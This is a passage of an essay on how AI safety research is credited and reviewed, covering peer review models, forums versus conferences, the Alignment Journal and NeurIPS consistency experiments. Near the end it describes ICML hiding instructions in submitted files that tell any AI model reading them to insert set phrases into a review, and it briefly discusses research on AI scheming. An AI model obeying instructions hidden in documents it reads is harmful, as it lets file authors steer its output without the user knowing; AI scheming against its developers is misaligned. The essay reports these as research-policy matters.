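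In the paper's appendix, Hendrycks and colleagues rate twelve problems for importance, tractability and neglect, judging neglect mainly by the attention a problem gets at leading conferences. They put only one, adversarial robustness, among the ten most researched topics. Three problems got the highest score for neglect, and two of these also got the lowest for tractability: working out which values AI should pursue, and avoiding unintended consequences. Reviewers may therefore have neglected some problems because nobody knew how to make progress on them, and more prestige wouldn't fix that. The third, machine learning for cybersecurity, looked both neglected and easy to advance, so persuading peers to work on it is much more likely to help.

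People recruited without being told the main reason for the work are less likely to notice when it strays from that purpose. Hendrycks and colleagues observed that robustness research largely studied attackers who could make only small, mathematically limited changes to an input. Real attackers have no such limit. A malware writer, for example, needs to get past the detector and doesn't care whether the file looks almost identical to harmless software. A field can thus take up a safety problem enthusiastically but settle on the version that is easiest to study.

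David Krueger, a machine learning academic who works on alignment, wants broad support for a different reason. He doubts that technical work alone can make AI safe enough, so he expects people will eventually have to agree not to develop or deploy certain systems. He thinks this will require many supporters in academia and beyond. People who joined the field for its interesting problems would not necessarily support such an agreement, so Krueger's aim requires persuading researchers of the danger itself.

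Safety researchers would also have to agree on what to tell everyone else. When Hendrycks collected feedback on the paper, well-informed readers often made opposite suggestions. Some thought certain alignment problems were unimportant, while others thought the same problems were the most critical.

### How credit moves people between problems

Prestige is a form of credit. Philosophers of science have built simple models of how the pursuit of credit spreads researchers across problems, and two of these models have been especially influential.

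In Philip Kitcher's 1990 model, a scientific community can work on a problem using two methods, one more promising than the other. Extra people improve each method's chances, but each new person adds less than the one before, so beyond some point the community would do better to send the next person to the less promising method. Scientists who cared only about backing the likelier method would all choose the same one. The desire for credit leads some to switch to the other method, where they would share it with fewer people, and the community divides its labour better than it would if its members had purer motives.

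In 2003, Michael Strevens set out to explain the priority rule, which gives all the credit for a discovery to the first person to make it and none to the runners-up, however close they came. Society usually gains little from a second discovery of the same thing. Strevens argued that the rule is well suited to allocating researchers efficiently among projects. In his model, the credit for a discovery reflects its value to society.

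Safety advocates are in effect complaining that credit does not reflect that value. An example with invented numbers shows the harm such an error can do. Ten researchers can each work on problem A or problem B, and a solution to either is worth 10. If *n* people work on a problem, they solve it with probability 1 − 0.8ⁿ, so one person has a 20% chance of success, two have 36% and ten have 89%. Those working on the same problem share the credit equally. Their peers value a solution to A correctly at 10 but may misjudge B, and each researcher chooses the problem with the higher expected credit.

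Suppose the peers give B a credit of 4. With all ten researchers on A, each expects credit of 10 × 0.893 ÷ 10, or about 0.89. A researcher who moved to B alone would expect 4 × 0.2, or 0.8, so nobody moves.

If the credit for B rises to 6, the first person to switch to B expects 1.2. A second follows, because two people on B expect 1.08 each, while staying on A with eight others would bring 0.96. A third would expect 0.98 on B, but the eight people still on A expect 1.04 each, so no one else moves. If the credit for B is 10, the researchers split evenly.

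| Credit peers give B | People on A | People on B | Expected true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10 | 0 | 8.9 |
| 6 | 8 | 2 | 11.9 |
| 10 | 5 | 5 | 13.4 |
| 20 | 1 | 9 | 10.7 |

Correcting the peers' opinion of B raises the expected value by half, from 8.9 to 13.4, with the same number of researchers. But B attracts nobody until its credit passes about 4.5, so advocates could raise a neglected problem's credit from 1 to 4 without changing what anyone works on. They could also raise it too far. If the peers credit B at 20, nine people work on it and the expected value falls to 10.7.

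The example favors persuasion because it assumes that researchers can change subjects without losing time or effort, and it leaves out how publication pressure distorts credit. It also assumes that both problems are equally valuable, when people are usually arguing about their relative value.

### Peers without peer review

Nobody in this example reviews a paper before publication. Heesen and Bright (2021) point out in *Is Peer Review a Good Idea?* that such review plays no particular role in Kitcher's or Strevens's analysis either. Those models depend on scientists expecting recognition for real achievements, and that recognition can come after publication and from anyone.

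Heesen and Bright, philosophers of science, want to abolish review before publication. Authors would post their work online when they thought it was ready, and could revise it in response to comments. Journals would then choose from these public papers with the help of reviewers. Parts of mathematics and physics already work much like this. The expected gains include faster publication, less unwanted reviewing and less power for a few editors. Heesen and Bright concluded that, on the available evidence, each consideration either favours their proposal or is neutral, although they admitted that evidence was missing on some points.

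Heesen and Bright distinguish two kinds of credit. Researchers get short-run credit when a journal accepts a paper, which depends on how much an editor and up to three reviewers predict colleagues will value it. Long-run credit consists of citations, prizes and places in textbooks, which show how much colleagues valued the paper after it was published. Heesen and Bright consider long-run credit the better measure and want careers to depend on it more.

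Heesen and Bright doubt that abolishing review before publication would free researchers from fashion. Anyone who wants credit must still work on things that colleagues will notice and build on, so they will keep trying to guess what those colleagues like. Safety advocates would therefore still have to win over their peers if NeurIPS stopped reviewing papers. Three unimpressed reviewers also don't decide a paper's influence, because a rejected paper can still change a field if enough people use it.

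History supports the distinction between persuading peers and passing peer review. When Polanyi described his republic in 1962, journals already used referees, as he mentioned, but some of the most important ones could still publish without them. According to Elton, *Nature* did not require peer review until 1973, and *The Lancet* did not until 1976.

Preprints already take machine learning partway to what Heesen and Bright propose, but a doctoral student who needs a job next year can't wait for long-run credit.

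According to Elton, the psychologist Adam Mastroianni called peer review a "failed experiment" in his essay *The Rise and Fall of Peer Review* because it does not stop bad research from being published. He later told Elton that he objected to any universal system and wanted researchers to try many ways of sharing results. He had posted one of his own papers online and received more than 100 comments, but Elton judged that only 5–10% of them offered criticism or useful feedback. Yet even Mastroianni, a leading critic of peer review, advises researchers to convince their peers. He tells students that going viral isn't the point and that they should try to reach the people who could build on their findings.

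Elton, a physicist by training, responded by defending review before publication. In four studies, reviewers caught 15% to 34% of the errors that experimenters had planted in manuscripts. He conceded that these figures were low, though they came from just two medical journals. In a 2008 survey of 3,040 scientists, however, 90% agreed that peer review had improved their work, most often the writing. Blind review can also give an unknown author a fair hearing and a couple of expert readers.

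These are good reasons to have someone check a paper, but they don't show that reviewers choose subjects well. Elton conceded that peer review can let some lines of research dominate at the expense of others. His example was Alzheimer's disease, where the dominance of the amyloid hypothesis drew money and talent away from more promising ideas. For anyone who wants reviewers to set priorities, this problem matters more than how many errors reviewers catch.

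Rowbottom (2022) replied to Heesen and Bright in *Peer review may not be such a bad idea*, objecting that they had not counted the drawbacks of switching systems or the possible benefits of early review in avoiding bias. Heesen and Bright had themselves worried about one kind of bias, the Matthew effect, in which famous authors get more credit than their work deserves. If nobody assigns readers to papers, people may simply read the researchers they have heard of. Heesen and Bright leave open whether this would be worse than the favouritism reviewers already show. In safety research, it would probably favour well-known laboratories over newcomers.

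Heesen and Bright judged systems only by how efficiently they produce knowledge, so they counted faster publication as a benefit. That is reasonable for most papers, but delay may be useful for one that explains how to misuse a model. The vetting panel that the Partnership on AI proposed would have to see such a paper before the public did. Preprints already weaken any such check.

### Are the other judges worse?

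The case for persuading peers depends heavily on the faults of the alternatives, and the evidence about those is uneven.

Governments have made some terrible choices about research. Polanyi's example was the Soviet Union, which stopped genetics research for 25 years. In the 1970s, Representative John Conlan pressed to give the US Congress direct power over what the National Science Foundation funded. Elton describes how hearings in 1975 helped establish a system in which researchers in a field judged the proposals instead. So peer review of grants gained some of its standing from a wish to keep politicians from choosing projects.

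Elton's example for online communities is LK-99, a material that its discoverers said conducted electricity without resistance at room temperature. He writes that experts almost universally dismissed it from the first day, but it attracted enormous attention on Twitter, and laboratories dropped other work to test it. In his other examples, however, experts also put effort into false findings. When physicists at CERN reported particles travelling faster than light in 2011, their colleagues wrote hundreds of papers to explain a result that came from a loose cable. Elton also acknowledges that open discussion may expose false findings sooner.

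The evidence against companies as judges of research is weaker. Boeing's failures show that a company under competitive pressure may sell an unsafe product, but not that a company laboratory chooses worse research problems than conference reviewers do. Many reviewers also work for AI companies, so the two groups of judges overlap.

Funders are also hard to separate from peers, because they often ask panels of researchers for advice. A funder could follow Weinberg's division by letting experts judge whether an applicant is competent and deciding for itself whether the problem matters.

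Perhaps the best argument for peers is that their mistakes are easier to escape. *Science* and *Nature* both rejected Kary Mullis's paper on the polymerase chain reaction, a method of copying DNA that later won him a Nobel Prize, but he was able to publish it in *Methods in Enzymology*. Soviet geneticists could not turn to another government when their own rejected their field. But this is an argument for having many independent judges, which a field with a dozen private funders might also have.

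Persuasion is also slow. Polanyi noted that quantum theory took eleven years to win final acceptance. Hendrycks worried in his comment that research aimed only at AGI would not attract enough people in time, which was partly why he started with familiar problems.

Polanyi's rule that money should follow distinguished scientists is also hard to apply in a new field. Researchers become distinguished by producing results, and someone has to pay for that work before most of their peers are convinced. Safety advocates who want to persuade the field may therefore have to rely at first on funders and companies, which under this argument are worse judges than peers.

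## The case for judging safety research outside the conferences

Safety researchers who want to persuade machine learning researchers usually have to write the kind of paper that machine learning conferences accept. Some think the drawbacks of doing this outweigh the benefits, so they post their work on forums, blogs and preprint servers instead and let readers who already know the subject judge it.

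### What a conference paper costs

One complaint is that conference review is too slow. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety non-profit Apollo Research, points out that even the fastest conferences take about three months. He thinks three months at the frontier of AI is "like three years in the rest of the world". NeurIPS takes nearly five months, so an experiment can be out of date before the paper is accepted.

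Preprints solve much of this problem for readers. Adam Gleave, who founded the safety non-profit FAR.AI, told Transformer that people have usually seen a conference's big papers on Twitter already. But authors still wait months for reviewers' criticism and still have to write the paper. Jacob Hilton, who runs the Alignment Research Center, described the view of someone who expects human-level AI within two years: "We can't be standing around writing." That objection applies to papers in general, since a preprint takes nearly as long to write.

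Reviewers may also not know the subject, as the NeurIPS chairs conceded about new topics. In April 2026, the founders of the Alignment Journal, a new journal for research on aligning AI with human values, called the conferences' reviewing pool "restricted, rushed, and weakly motivated". They thought established journals had a similar problem, because people there often don't know the alignment literature or the problems that motivate it. Such reviewers can do harm without being hostile, because authors have to use space explaining why their problem matters. If that takes three of the nine pages NeurIPS allows, six are left for the result.

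Conferences can even reject a paper for reasons unrelated to its quality. *Information Transit Got the Wrong Man*, a scathing 2026 blog post about ICML, describes how the organisers hid watermarks in submitted files to catch reviewers who used AI after agreeing not to. They flagged about 800 reviews and rejected some 500 papers that the offending reviewers had written or co-written, even when their co-authors had followed every rule.

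The journal's founders also think that machine learning conferences overemphasise short-term gains in capability at the expense of long-term understanding. Much of the field measures progress with benchmarks, which are fixed tests for scoring and comparing methods. Someone who proves that a certain way of controlling AI can't work has no benchmark score to show reviewers.

Researchers who expect such reviewers may choose a different problem in the first place, which would be worse than slowing their papers down. In 2023, a researcher who worked on alignment partly through neuroscience estimated that, for some people and projects, getting results into a machine learning conference would cut the useful work they did by half or more, and that the loss would be much bigger if it affected what they chose to work on.

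That estimate is one person's impression, with no measurements behind it. Paperwork alone probably couldn't account for it. Someone who writes two papers a year and spends an extra month getting each through review loses a sixth of the year. To lose half, they would also have to spend much of the remaining time on less useful work. So the case against conferences depends heavily on whether the need for acceptance changes which problems people choose.

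### Seven desk rejections

Safety research can also be hard to publish in journals outside computer science. The economists Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner, who have written about the risk AI poses to humanity's survival, received seven desk rejections (rejections by an editor without peer review) from economics and futures journals.

This shows that work on AI risk can go to seven editors without reaching a reviewer, but it can't show why. The editors may have distrusted the subject, or they may have thought the work was weak or belonged in another journal.

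Seven refusals in a row may not be unusual. *Transparent publishing* (2026), from the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*, puts the journal's acceptance rate at 10.6% overall and 56.3% for papers that survive the editors' first look, so the editors must reject about four in five submissions at that first stage. If seven journals did the same, and their decisions were independent, seven submissions would all fail at this stage about 23% of the time. Economics journals may be more or less strict. Either way, a single case can't distinguish prejudice against a subject from ordinary selectiveness. That would require comparing papers on AI risk with similar papers on other subjects at the same journals.

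### Review by comment and reputation

The main alternative to a conference is a forum. Many alignment researchers post on LessWrong, which grew out of the rationalist community, a loose group of people who are interested in reasoning well and who worried about AI early. The Alignment Forum is a more selective offshoot. Its founders wrote that two decades earlier they might have put their effort into a conference or a journal, but they chose a forum because it could offer "much faster and more comprehensive forms of peer-review" (quoted in EA Forum, 2022).

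An author posts whenever the work is ready, at any length and usually without hiding their identity. Readers vote the post up or down, and votes from users with a good record on the site can count for more. Readers also comment, sometimes within hours, and the author can reply or correct the post. If the idea has merit, other people write posts that use or criticize it. An author's reputation then helps determine how many people read the next post.

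Anyone can join LessWrong, but joining the Alignment Forum, according to Transformer, requires "significant trust" from existing members, which a person can gain, for instance, by posting a lot of good alignment research on LessWrong. The moderators don't consider working on alignment for a living enough.

Heesen and Bright proposed something close to this for all of science, with papers published first and judged afterwards. One advantage over assigned review is that people comment because the subject interests them, whereas a NeurIPS reviewer may be reading the paper only because they submitted one of their own.

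Nobody has to read a forum post, and the founders of the Alignment Journal observed that a few pieces attract deep scrutiny while less popular ones often get no expert review. An author who gets no comments can't tell whether readers found no mistakes or never finished reading. A hiring committee that has no time to read an applicant's papers is also unlikely to read the comments under their posts.

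### Krueger's argument with the forum researchers

Krueger thought researchers outside universities and AI companies were making a mistake by not writing up their work properly and submitting it to machine learning conferences. In a 2023 LessWrong post, he gave a stylised account of conversations in which he had urged some of them to do so.

They told Krueger that everyone they wanted to talk to was already working with them. He replied that strangers might have useful expertise, and that machine learning researchers were becoming more interested in safety. They said they didn't know how to write machine learning papers. When he suggested that they learn, or hire someone who could, they said they were too busy and nobody wanted to do it. He concluded that they had an incentive problem, so perhaps funders should pay them only if they produced work that outsiders could follow.

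He also had what he called a cynical suspicion that not publishing shields researchers' work from outsiders, because anyone who wants to enter the area has to talk to them, and someone more skilled is less likely to turn up and show that they were wrong.

Several people objected to the claim that posting only on LessWrong shields authors from competition. They said that forum posts are free and easy to access, whereas many journals charge readers, and that authors who post only on LessWrong get fewer citations and are more likely to have their ideas taken without credit. One of them suggested that people exaggerate the downsides of writing academic papers because the work is boring and frustrating. Krueger answered that he wasn't accusing anyone of bad motives, but that these authors faced less competition, whatever their reasons, and so had less need to write clearly.

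Krueger's idea about funding met a different objection, that thousands of academics already depend on publishing papers for their income, so it was unclear why another dozen would help. A defender of his position replied that those academics were not being funded to work on the right problems.

One objector, the researcher who had estimated the halving of output, argued that climate modellers should spend most of their time building better models, working with other modellers and using their own jargon. Somebody has to explain the results to everyone else, but plenty of people enjoy doing that, and in alignment, academics like Krueger would always do some of it. The researcher also claimed to have reached far more neuroscientists by reading their papers and talking to them than by publishing in their journals. Some authors had remarked that nobody apart from their collaborators and referees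 seemed to have read their paper so closely.

Another commenter, who wrote for both journals and forums, thought this was the wrong calculation. A published paper mostly benefits people other than its author, so authors who weigh only what they themselves gain or lose will publish too little. It is also easy to think you are making progress on something a reviewer would quickly tell you has been done before. As for the neuroscientists, few people are that energetic about approaching strangers, and a young researcher without a doctorate may need a published paper before anyone takes them seriously.

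Both sides have a point, but about different people. Universities reward publication so strongly that an academic is more likely to write too many papers than too few. People whose salaries and friends come from the safety community have much less reason to write for outsiders, and Krueger was addressing them. The argument from public benefit also supports clear, public writing more strongly than it supports conference acceptance. Krueger's defender recommended starting with preprints, which bring many of the benefits without going through review.

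One participant who had defended the researchers' sincerity later agreed that more of them should publish, because the plan had been to do the research first and tell the world when the time was right, and there was no time left.

### What goes wrong in a closed circle

Transformer reports several problems that critics blame on the field's isolation. One concerns mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a model's behaviour by working out what its internal parts compute. Researchers in natural language processing, an older field that had studied language models for years, complained that newcomers ignored its conferences and so tended to "reinvent" or "rediscover" existing methods. Such duplication wastes time, and safety researchers believe they have little of it. A conference reviewer from the older field could have pointed out the earlier papers, but only if that reviewer were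 one of the three assigned.

Fashion is another problem. Hendrycks has called the enthusiasm for mechanistic interpretability "misguided" and attributed it to the views of Anthropic's leaders and of sympathetic funders. If he is right, a small group with money and prestige can influence a field about as much as conference reviewers can, without having to give written reasons. Since January 2024, a single funder, Coefficient Giving, has put more than $205 million into groups working on the transition to very powerful AI. The magazine Transformer made the criticism even though Coefficient Giving is its main funder.

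Standing in such a community depends largely on who trusts you. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had been choosing people for a new team, told Transformer that it was much easier to take someone he already knew, because he had to vet anyone else from scratch. Choosing acquaintances is a sensible way to save time, but it also keeps out capable strangers. Peer review has its own favouritism, but an accepted paper gives a stranger some evidence of ability.

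A good reputation inside the circle may also count for little outside it. Krueger wrote on LessWrong that some established academics place its users at the peak of "mount stupid", where people know very little about a subject but are extremely confident. These academics had seen users treat speculative claims about how future AI would reason as settled. Posting on the forum might therefore win a researcher hundreds of admirers there but make it harder to persuade a computer science department.

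The most serious criticism concerns the quality of the evidence. Some safety researchers study scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues goals its developers did not intend. In a paper quoted by Transformer, researchers compared this work with attempts to teach language to apes in the 1970s. Trainers had reported that chimpanzees were combining signs into something like sentences. The psychologist Herbert Terrace, who had raised a chimpanzee called Nim for such a project, later reviewed the videotapes and found that Nim was mostly copying or responding to the teachers.

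The critics saw similar conditions in research on scheming. A small, overlapping set of authors wrote most of the papers. They belonged to a tight-knit community and already expected AI to become dangerous soon. Such researchers may over-interpret ambiguous results without intending to mislead. The critics wanted stricter methods because they took the risk of scheming seriously.

The comparison is a good reason to worry about bias but a weak argument for peer review. *Science*, a leading peer-reviewed journal, published an optimistic report on the chimpanzee Washoe in 1969 and Terrace's refutation ten years later. The correction came from a researcher in the field who had hoped for the opposite result and had kept good enough records to check it. Safety researchers could do the same without submitting anything to NeurIPS, by releasing full transcripts of their experiments and inviting sceptics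 to reanalyse them.

Researchers inside frontier companies can't always do this, since their employers control what they publish.

### A journal as a middle course

The Alignment Journal is an attempt to keep expert review while avoiding both the conference schedule and the unevenness of the forums. Its managing editors are Jess Riedel and Dan MacKinlay. Eight senior editors make the scholarly decisions, among them Dylan Hadfield-Menell of MIT and Vanessa Kosoy, who works on mathematical theories of safe agents. Authors can submit at any time but must first post a preprint under their own names. Readers can therefore see the work at once, but unknown authors lose the protection of double-blind review.

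The Alignment Journal pays its reviewers. Under the example scale it published in April, a reviewer would get $100 plus $20 for each page, and double that for an excellent review. Each week ahead of a nominal four-week deadline would add $100, and writing a public summary of the review would add $300. A standard review of a 20-page paper, delivered a week early, would earn $600. An excellent one delivered two weeks early, with the summary, would earn $1,500.

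The founders think spending about $3,000 per paper is reasonable, since they estimate that a typical American research paper costs $50,000 to $200,000 to produce. This seems affordable for a small journal, but NeurIPS would have needed about $65 million to spend the same amount on each of its 2025 submissions.

They had tried a simpler version on the proceedings of ODYSSEY, a 2025 alignment conference. Reviewers could earn $200 for a useful review or $400 for an excellent one, and the trial cost about $850 per paper. The first reports arrived promptly, but reviewers were slow to reply to authors after the conference. The organisers couldn't tell whether the first reports were prompt because of the money or the conference deadline. When they described the trial in April, they hadn't yet paid the reviewers or asked their opinion of it.

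The public summary, which the founders first called a "reviewer abstract", may be the more useful idea. Readers learn from a conference decision only that a paper was accepted. In one ODYSSEY summary, an anonymous reviewer wrote that a paper on random neural networks was a "fairly straightforward extension of known results" but still useful. In another, the philosopher Daniel Herrmann warned that a decision theory paper's theorems relied on strong assumptions and that readers hoping for surprising mathematics might find the proofs anticlimactic. He also explained who would benefit from reading it anyway.

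Authors don't have to endorse the summary, but they can withdraw the paper if they can't agree on wording with the reviewers and editors. The founders had worried about quarrels but found very few at ODYSSEY. Under the journal's April plan, reviewers are anonymous while they discuss a paper, and the journal publishes their names by default if it accepts the paper, which gives them some credit for careful work. The founders admitted that a reviewer who unfairly gets a paper rejected could still remain unknown.

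The Alignment Journal is focusing first on theory, which its founders think existing venues serve badly. Its editors want claims whose importance "survives the deletion of any particular model, dataset, or benchmark", such as a theorem or a precise conceptual argument. They also want negative results, including failed attempts to formalise an idea. They will reject papers that only introduce a benchmark, or that test a model's abilities or tendencies without adding to theory. They welcome rigorous experiments on misalignment in frontier models, but much of the practical work that Hobbhahn wants to publish quickly would probably not qualify. For now, the journal is also unlikely to review work on the ethics, governance or social effects of AI.

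The journal's founders take almost the opposite view from Hecht and colleagues on harm to society. They consider it neither feasible nor appropriate for an academic journal to put much confidence in its own judgement of a paper's long-term effect on the world, and they plan an ethics review only for demonstrable, immediate harms. The journal still has to judge importance, because it requires a paper to be the most valuable thing that at least some alignment researchers could read now. Specialists can reasonably answer this narrower question, but it leaves them judging the value of their own field, which is what Weinberg warned about.

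The founders hope to reduce this problem by recruiting reviewers from neighbouring disciplines, much as Weinberg recommended. They publish a list of papers under review and let any researcher volunteer, although editors still check the volunteer's expertise. The Alignment Journal is also developing AI tools to find suitable reviewers whom the editors don't know. AI can also help review papers, but it can probably help less with deciding what matters. When the AI conference AAAI gave 22,977 submissions an AI review, survey respondents rated these reviews above human ones on six of nine measures of quality, including finding technical errors, but the AI reviews were weak at judging novelty and significance.

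Funding is harder to diversify. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund is paying for the journal's first year, with extra support from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, so donors concerned about AI risk are funding the review of research on AI risk.

MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues (2026) announced in *The Alignment Journal* on 22 October that the journal was open to everyone. The new journal had planned to take its first submissions in April at the earliest. Its founders hope eventually to get a paper from submission to publication in about a month, whereas JAIR expects an accepted paper to take 41.7 weeks.

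On that date, the Alignment Journal listed four papers under review and none as published. It gave no acceptance rate or review times. One of the papers is about when an AI system trained on an imperfect measure of human values would cause a catastrophe, a question that can be studied without a benchmark. The editors had found three of the nine reviewers they wanted for the four papers.

The journal also does not allow authors to publish the same work at a conference, although it will consider a substantially expanded version of a conference paper. Giving up a conference publication is a bigger risk for a doctoral student than for an established researcher.

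## Whether reviewers agree enough to steer a field

Hecht and colleagues wanted reviewers to make authors face the harm their work might do, and Hendrycks wanted machine learning researchers to value safety work. Neither plan works well if a paper's acceptance depends mostly on who reviews it, because authors then have little reason to change subjects to please reviewers. NeurIPS tested this in 2014 and 2021 by sending the same papers to two separate committees.

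### Two committees, one paper

Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, looked back at the first of these consistency experiments, which they had run as program chairs. They chose about a tenth of the 1,678 submissions at random and split the reviewers into two committees that judged those papers independently. One committee accepted 43 papers and the other 44, but only 22 were on both lists, so each committee rejected about half of the papers the other accepted. Overall, they disagreed on about a quarter of the sample. Many people were surprised, although Cortes had predicted 25% disagreement and Lawrence 20%.

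By 2021 NeurIPS had more than five times as many submissions, and researchers often complained that growth had made its decisions more random. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes how that year's chairs repeated the experiment on a larger sample. They gave each chosen paper two area chairs and twice the usual number of reviewers, split them at random into two committees, and told neither committee about the other.

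| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers reviewed twice | 166 | 882 |
| Conflicting decisions | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Conflicts expected from random decisions | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee refused | about 50% | 50.6% |
| Rejected papers that the other committee accepted | 17.5% | 14.9% |
| Correlation between the committees' average scores | 0.55 | 0.586 |

The committees agreed more often than chance would predict in both years, and growth doesn't seem to have made them less consistent. But they still disagreed at a rate closer to chance than to zero.

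Many of the conflicts in 2021 were mild. When the chairs showed area chairs the other committee's reviews, the area chairs described the paper as borderline, with no real disagreement, in 48% of their answers. If near misses count as agreement, the rate of conflict falls to 16%. On 24 papers, however, each committee was unanimous and the two reached opposite decisions.

Reviewers agreed least about which papers deserved special honours. One committee picked 29 papers for talks or "spotlights" and the other picked 25, with only three in common. This suggests that honours, the most visible way to promote a subject, are also the most arbitrary. Each committee also flagged 20-odd papers for ethics review, again with only three in common.

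For 50 papers, authors replied only to the reviews of whichever copy had the better scores, which could have created false disagreement. Only two of these papers were accepted, so this explains very few of the 203 conflicts. Uneven effort by authors who replied to the reviews of both copies may have mattered more.

According to *The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026), the two NeurIPS trials are still the only direct measurements of how often committees disagree. Huang, an independent researcher, used 134,912 public reviews to simulate second committees for ICLR from 2017 to 2025, and estimated that the two committees would have disagreed on 20–25% of papers. Submissions grew 24-fold over those years, but Huang found no reliable trend in disagreement. When Huang checked the method against the 2021 NeurIPS trial, it gave 21.9%, but the true figure without withdrawn papers was 26.6%, so disagreement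 at ICLR is probably somewhat higher than estimated.

An earlier simulation, in *An Open Review of OpenReview* (2020), estimated the reproducibility of ICLR decisions at 75% in 2017 and 66% in 2020, but Huang's longer series doesn't support that decline. The simulation also estimated reproducibility at 59% for computer vision and 68% for theory. If that gap is real, reviewers could steer theorists more easily than computer vision researchers.

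### What reviewers agree on

Cortes and Lawrence also used the 2014 data to split each score into three parts: the quality that all of a paper's reviewers saw in it, the reviewer's general harshness or generosity, and the reviewer's personal opinion of the paper. After they corrected for harshness, personal opinion accounted for about half of the remaining variation.

Seven years after the conference, they checked whether scores had predicted citations. Among the 414 accepted papers, the correlation was 0.05, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Among the 680 rejected papers they could trace, it was 0.22. One rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones. They concluded that reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones.

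This is partly to be expected, because accepted papers all have fairly high scores, and a narrow range of scores makes any correlation harder to find. Citations also measure popularity, not only merit. Still, the result suggests that acceptance by a few reviewers, the short-run credit Heesen and Bright described, is not a good forecast of long-run credit.

More agreement wouldn't necessarily fix this. Cortes and Lawrence pointed out that two committees could agree perfectly by counting references and accepting the papers with the most. They argued that varied mistakes may be better than consistent ones, because the same kind of paper won't lose out every time.

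### How noise weakens a reward

An example with invented numbers shows how inconsistent reviews weaken steering. Suppose a paper's score is its quality plus reviewer noise, both independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the conference accepts the top quarter of scores. The scores then have a standard deviation of √2, so the cutoff is 0.674 × √2, or about 0.95. A paper of average quality gets in only if the noise exceeds 0.95, which happens 17% of the time.

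Now suppose reviewers add a bonus of 0.5 for relevance to safety, and so few papers qualify that the cutoff doesn't change. An average paper with the bonus then needs noise above only 0.45 to clear the cutoff, so its chance nearly doubles, to 32.5%.

If the noise has a standard deviation of 2, the cutoff rises to 1.51. Luck then plays a larger part, so an average paper has a 22.5% chance of clearing the cutoff even without the bonus, and the bonus raises that chance by much less than it does when the noise is smaller.

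| Standard deviation of noise | Average paper, no bonus | Average paper, with bonus | Safety papers of all qualities, with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.0% | 32.5% | 37.4% |
| 2 | 22.5% | 30.7% | 32.6% |

Without the bonus, 25% of safety papers would get in, so the bonus gives them a clear advantage even in the noisier case.

NeurIPS is probably nearer the first row. In this model, two committees' scores have a correlation of 0.5 when the noise has a standard deviation of 1, and 0.2 when it has a standard deviation of 2. The actual correlation at NeurIPS in 2021 was a little above 0.5. But the model assumes that whatever reviewers agree on is quality, and some of their agreement may reflect shared fashion.

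A researcher would struggle to notice such a bonus from experience. Detecting the change from 17.0% to 32.5% with the usual 5% significance level and 80% power would take the results of about 120 average papers with the bonus and 120 without. Detecting the change from 22.5% to 30.7% would take about 450 of each. Nobody writes that many papers, so researchers would have to learn about the bonus from the conference's announcements or from colleagues.

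Authors can also resubmit rejected papers elsewhere, which reduces one conference's influence. Cortes and Lawrence found 427 of the papers that NeurIPS rejected in 2014 in other publications, including leading conferences. With the lower level of noise, an average paper has a 43% chance of getting into at least one of three conferences. If only the first gives the safety bonus, that chance rises to 54%. This gain of 11 percentage points is smaller than the 15.5-point gain at the first conference alone.

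### AI help and its policing

Reviewers now often use AI, which could make them more or less consistent. In 2026, ICML had one rule that banned reviewers from using AI at all and another that let them use it to understand papers and polish their own writing, but not to judge the work. In a randomised experiment, Dudík and ten co-authors took the 16,877 papers whose authors would accept either rule and moved a random tenth of them under the ban.

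The rule made almost no difference. ICML accepted 27.0% of the papers under the ban and 26.5% of the others, and their average scores were 3.31 and 3.32 out of 6. The researchers also assigned some willing reviewers to a rule at random. On the 940 papers reviewed by both groups, the average scores differed by 0.002. Reviews under the permissive rule were slightly longer.

This tested the effect of the ban rather than the effect of AI, since many reviewers broke the ban. The 22.5% who admitted using AI under the ban were answering a voluntary survey that excluded everyone ICML had caught. Detection software, which makes mistakes, classed only 52% of sampled reviews of papers under the ban as human-written, against 37% for the other papers. The ban did change what reviewers did, so the lack of any effect on scores is more informative than if they had ignored it. But AI help could have raised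 scores for familiar subjects and lowered them for unfamiliar ones without changing the average.

ICML enforced the ban with the hidden watermarks described earlier. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes them as instructions for any AI model reading the file to include two particular phrases in its review. The organisers drew the phrases at random from a dictionary of 170,000, and put the chance of even one false match among all reviews under the ban at 1 in 10,000. They caught 506 reviewers, of whom 398 were reviewing because they had submitted papers of their own. ICML rejected those papers, 497 in total.

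The trap mainly catches reviewers who upload the file to an AI model and paste its answer into the form. It flagged about 1.5% of the reviews covered by the ban, so it probably missed most of the AI use that the survey and the detection software suggest.

NeurIPS set a similar trap this year, and it confused at least one honest reviewer. Sören Auer, a computer scientist at Leibniz University Hannover, told the news site The Transmitter, in an article that The Scientist (2026) republished, that he sometimes converts papers to Word documents, which makes some of the hidden text visible. He initially rejected one paper because he thought its authors had planted the instructions to get a better review, but changed his mind after finding the same instructions in a second paper. NeurIPS told reviewers who noticed the text not to penalise the authors, but Auer worried that others had rejected papers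 without asking, which would mean the trap itself had added some noise to the reviews.

Auer also objected to treating reviewers as suspects. Nihar Shah, who led the effort at ICML, replied that researchers had shown "overwhelming support" for it because they were tired of reviews pasted from a chatbot.

### Is the process beyond repair?

In *Information Transit Got the Wrong Man*, the computer scientist Ben Recht says he thinks the whole exercise was a farce. When ICML's chairs warned that a system without trust would become meaningless, he answered that it was "already meaningless", since in his view a conference simply approves a random 20–25% of submissions for people to put on their CVs. He thinks each new rule makes reviewing more mechanical and so better suited to AI. He wants a "dramatic teardown" and suggests that the fix may have to come from "spontaneous order", an idea close to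 Polanyi's republic.

Committees in both experiments agreed more often than they would have by chance, and they recognised weak papers better than Recht implies, so "random" is too strong. But he is nearly right about papers of middling quality, which are the kind an ordinary doctoral student is likely to write.

Noisy reviewing could also make itself worse. Jessica (2026), in *Treating AI review like the contentious policy design problem it is*, argues that noisier reviewing gives people more reason to submit sloppy papers, because they might get lucky. Those papers then overload the reviewers further. Huang's figures show no clear sign of such a spiral up to 2025, but submissions have jumped since then.

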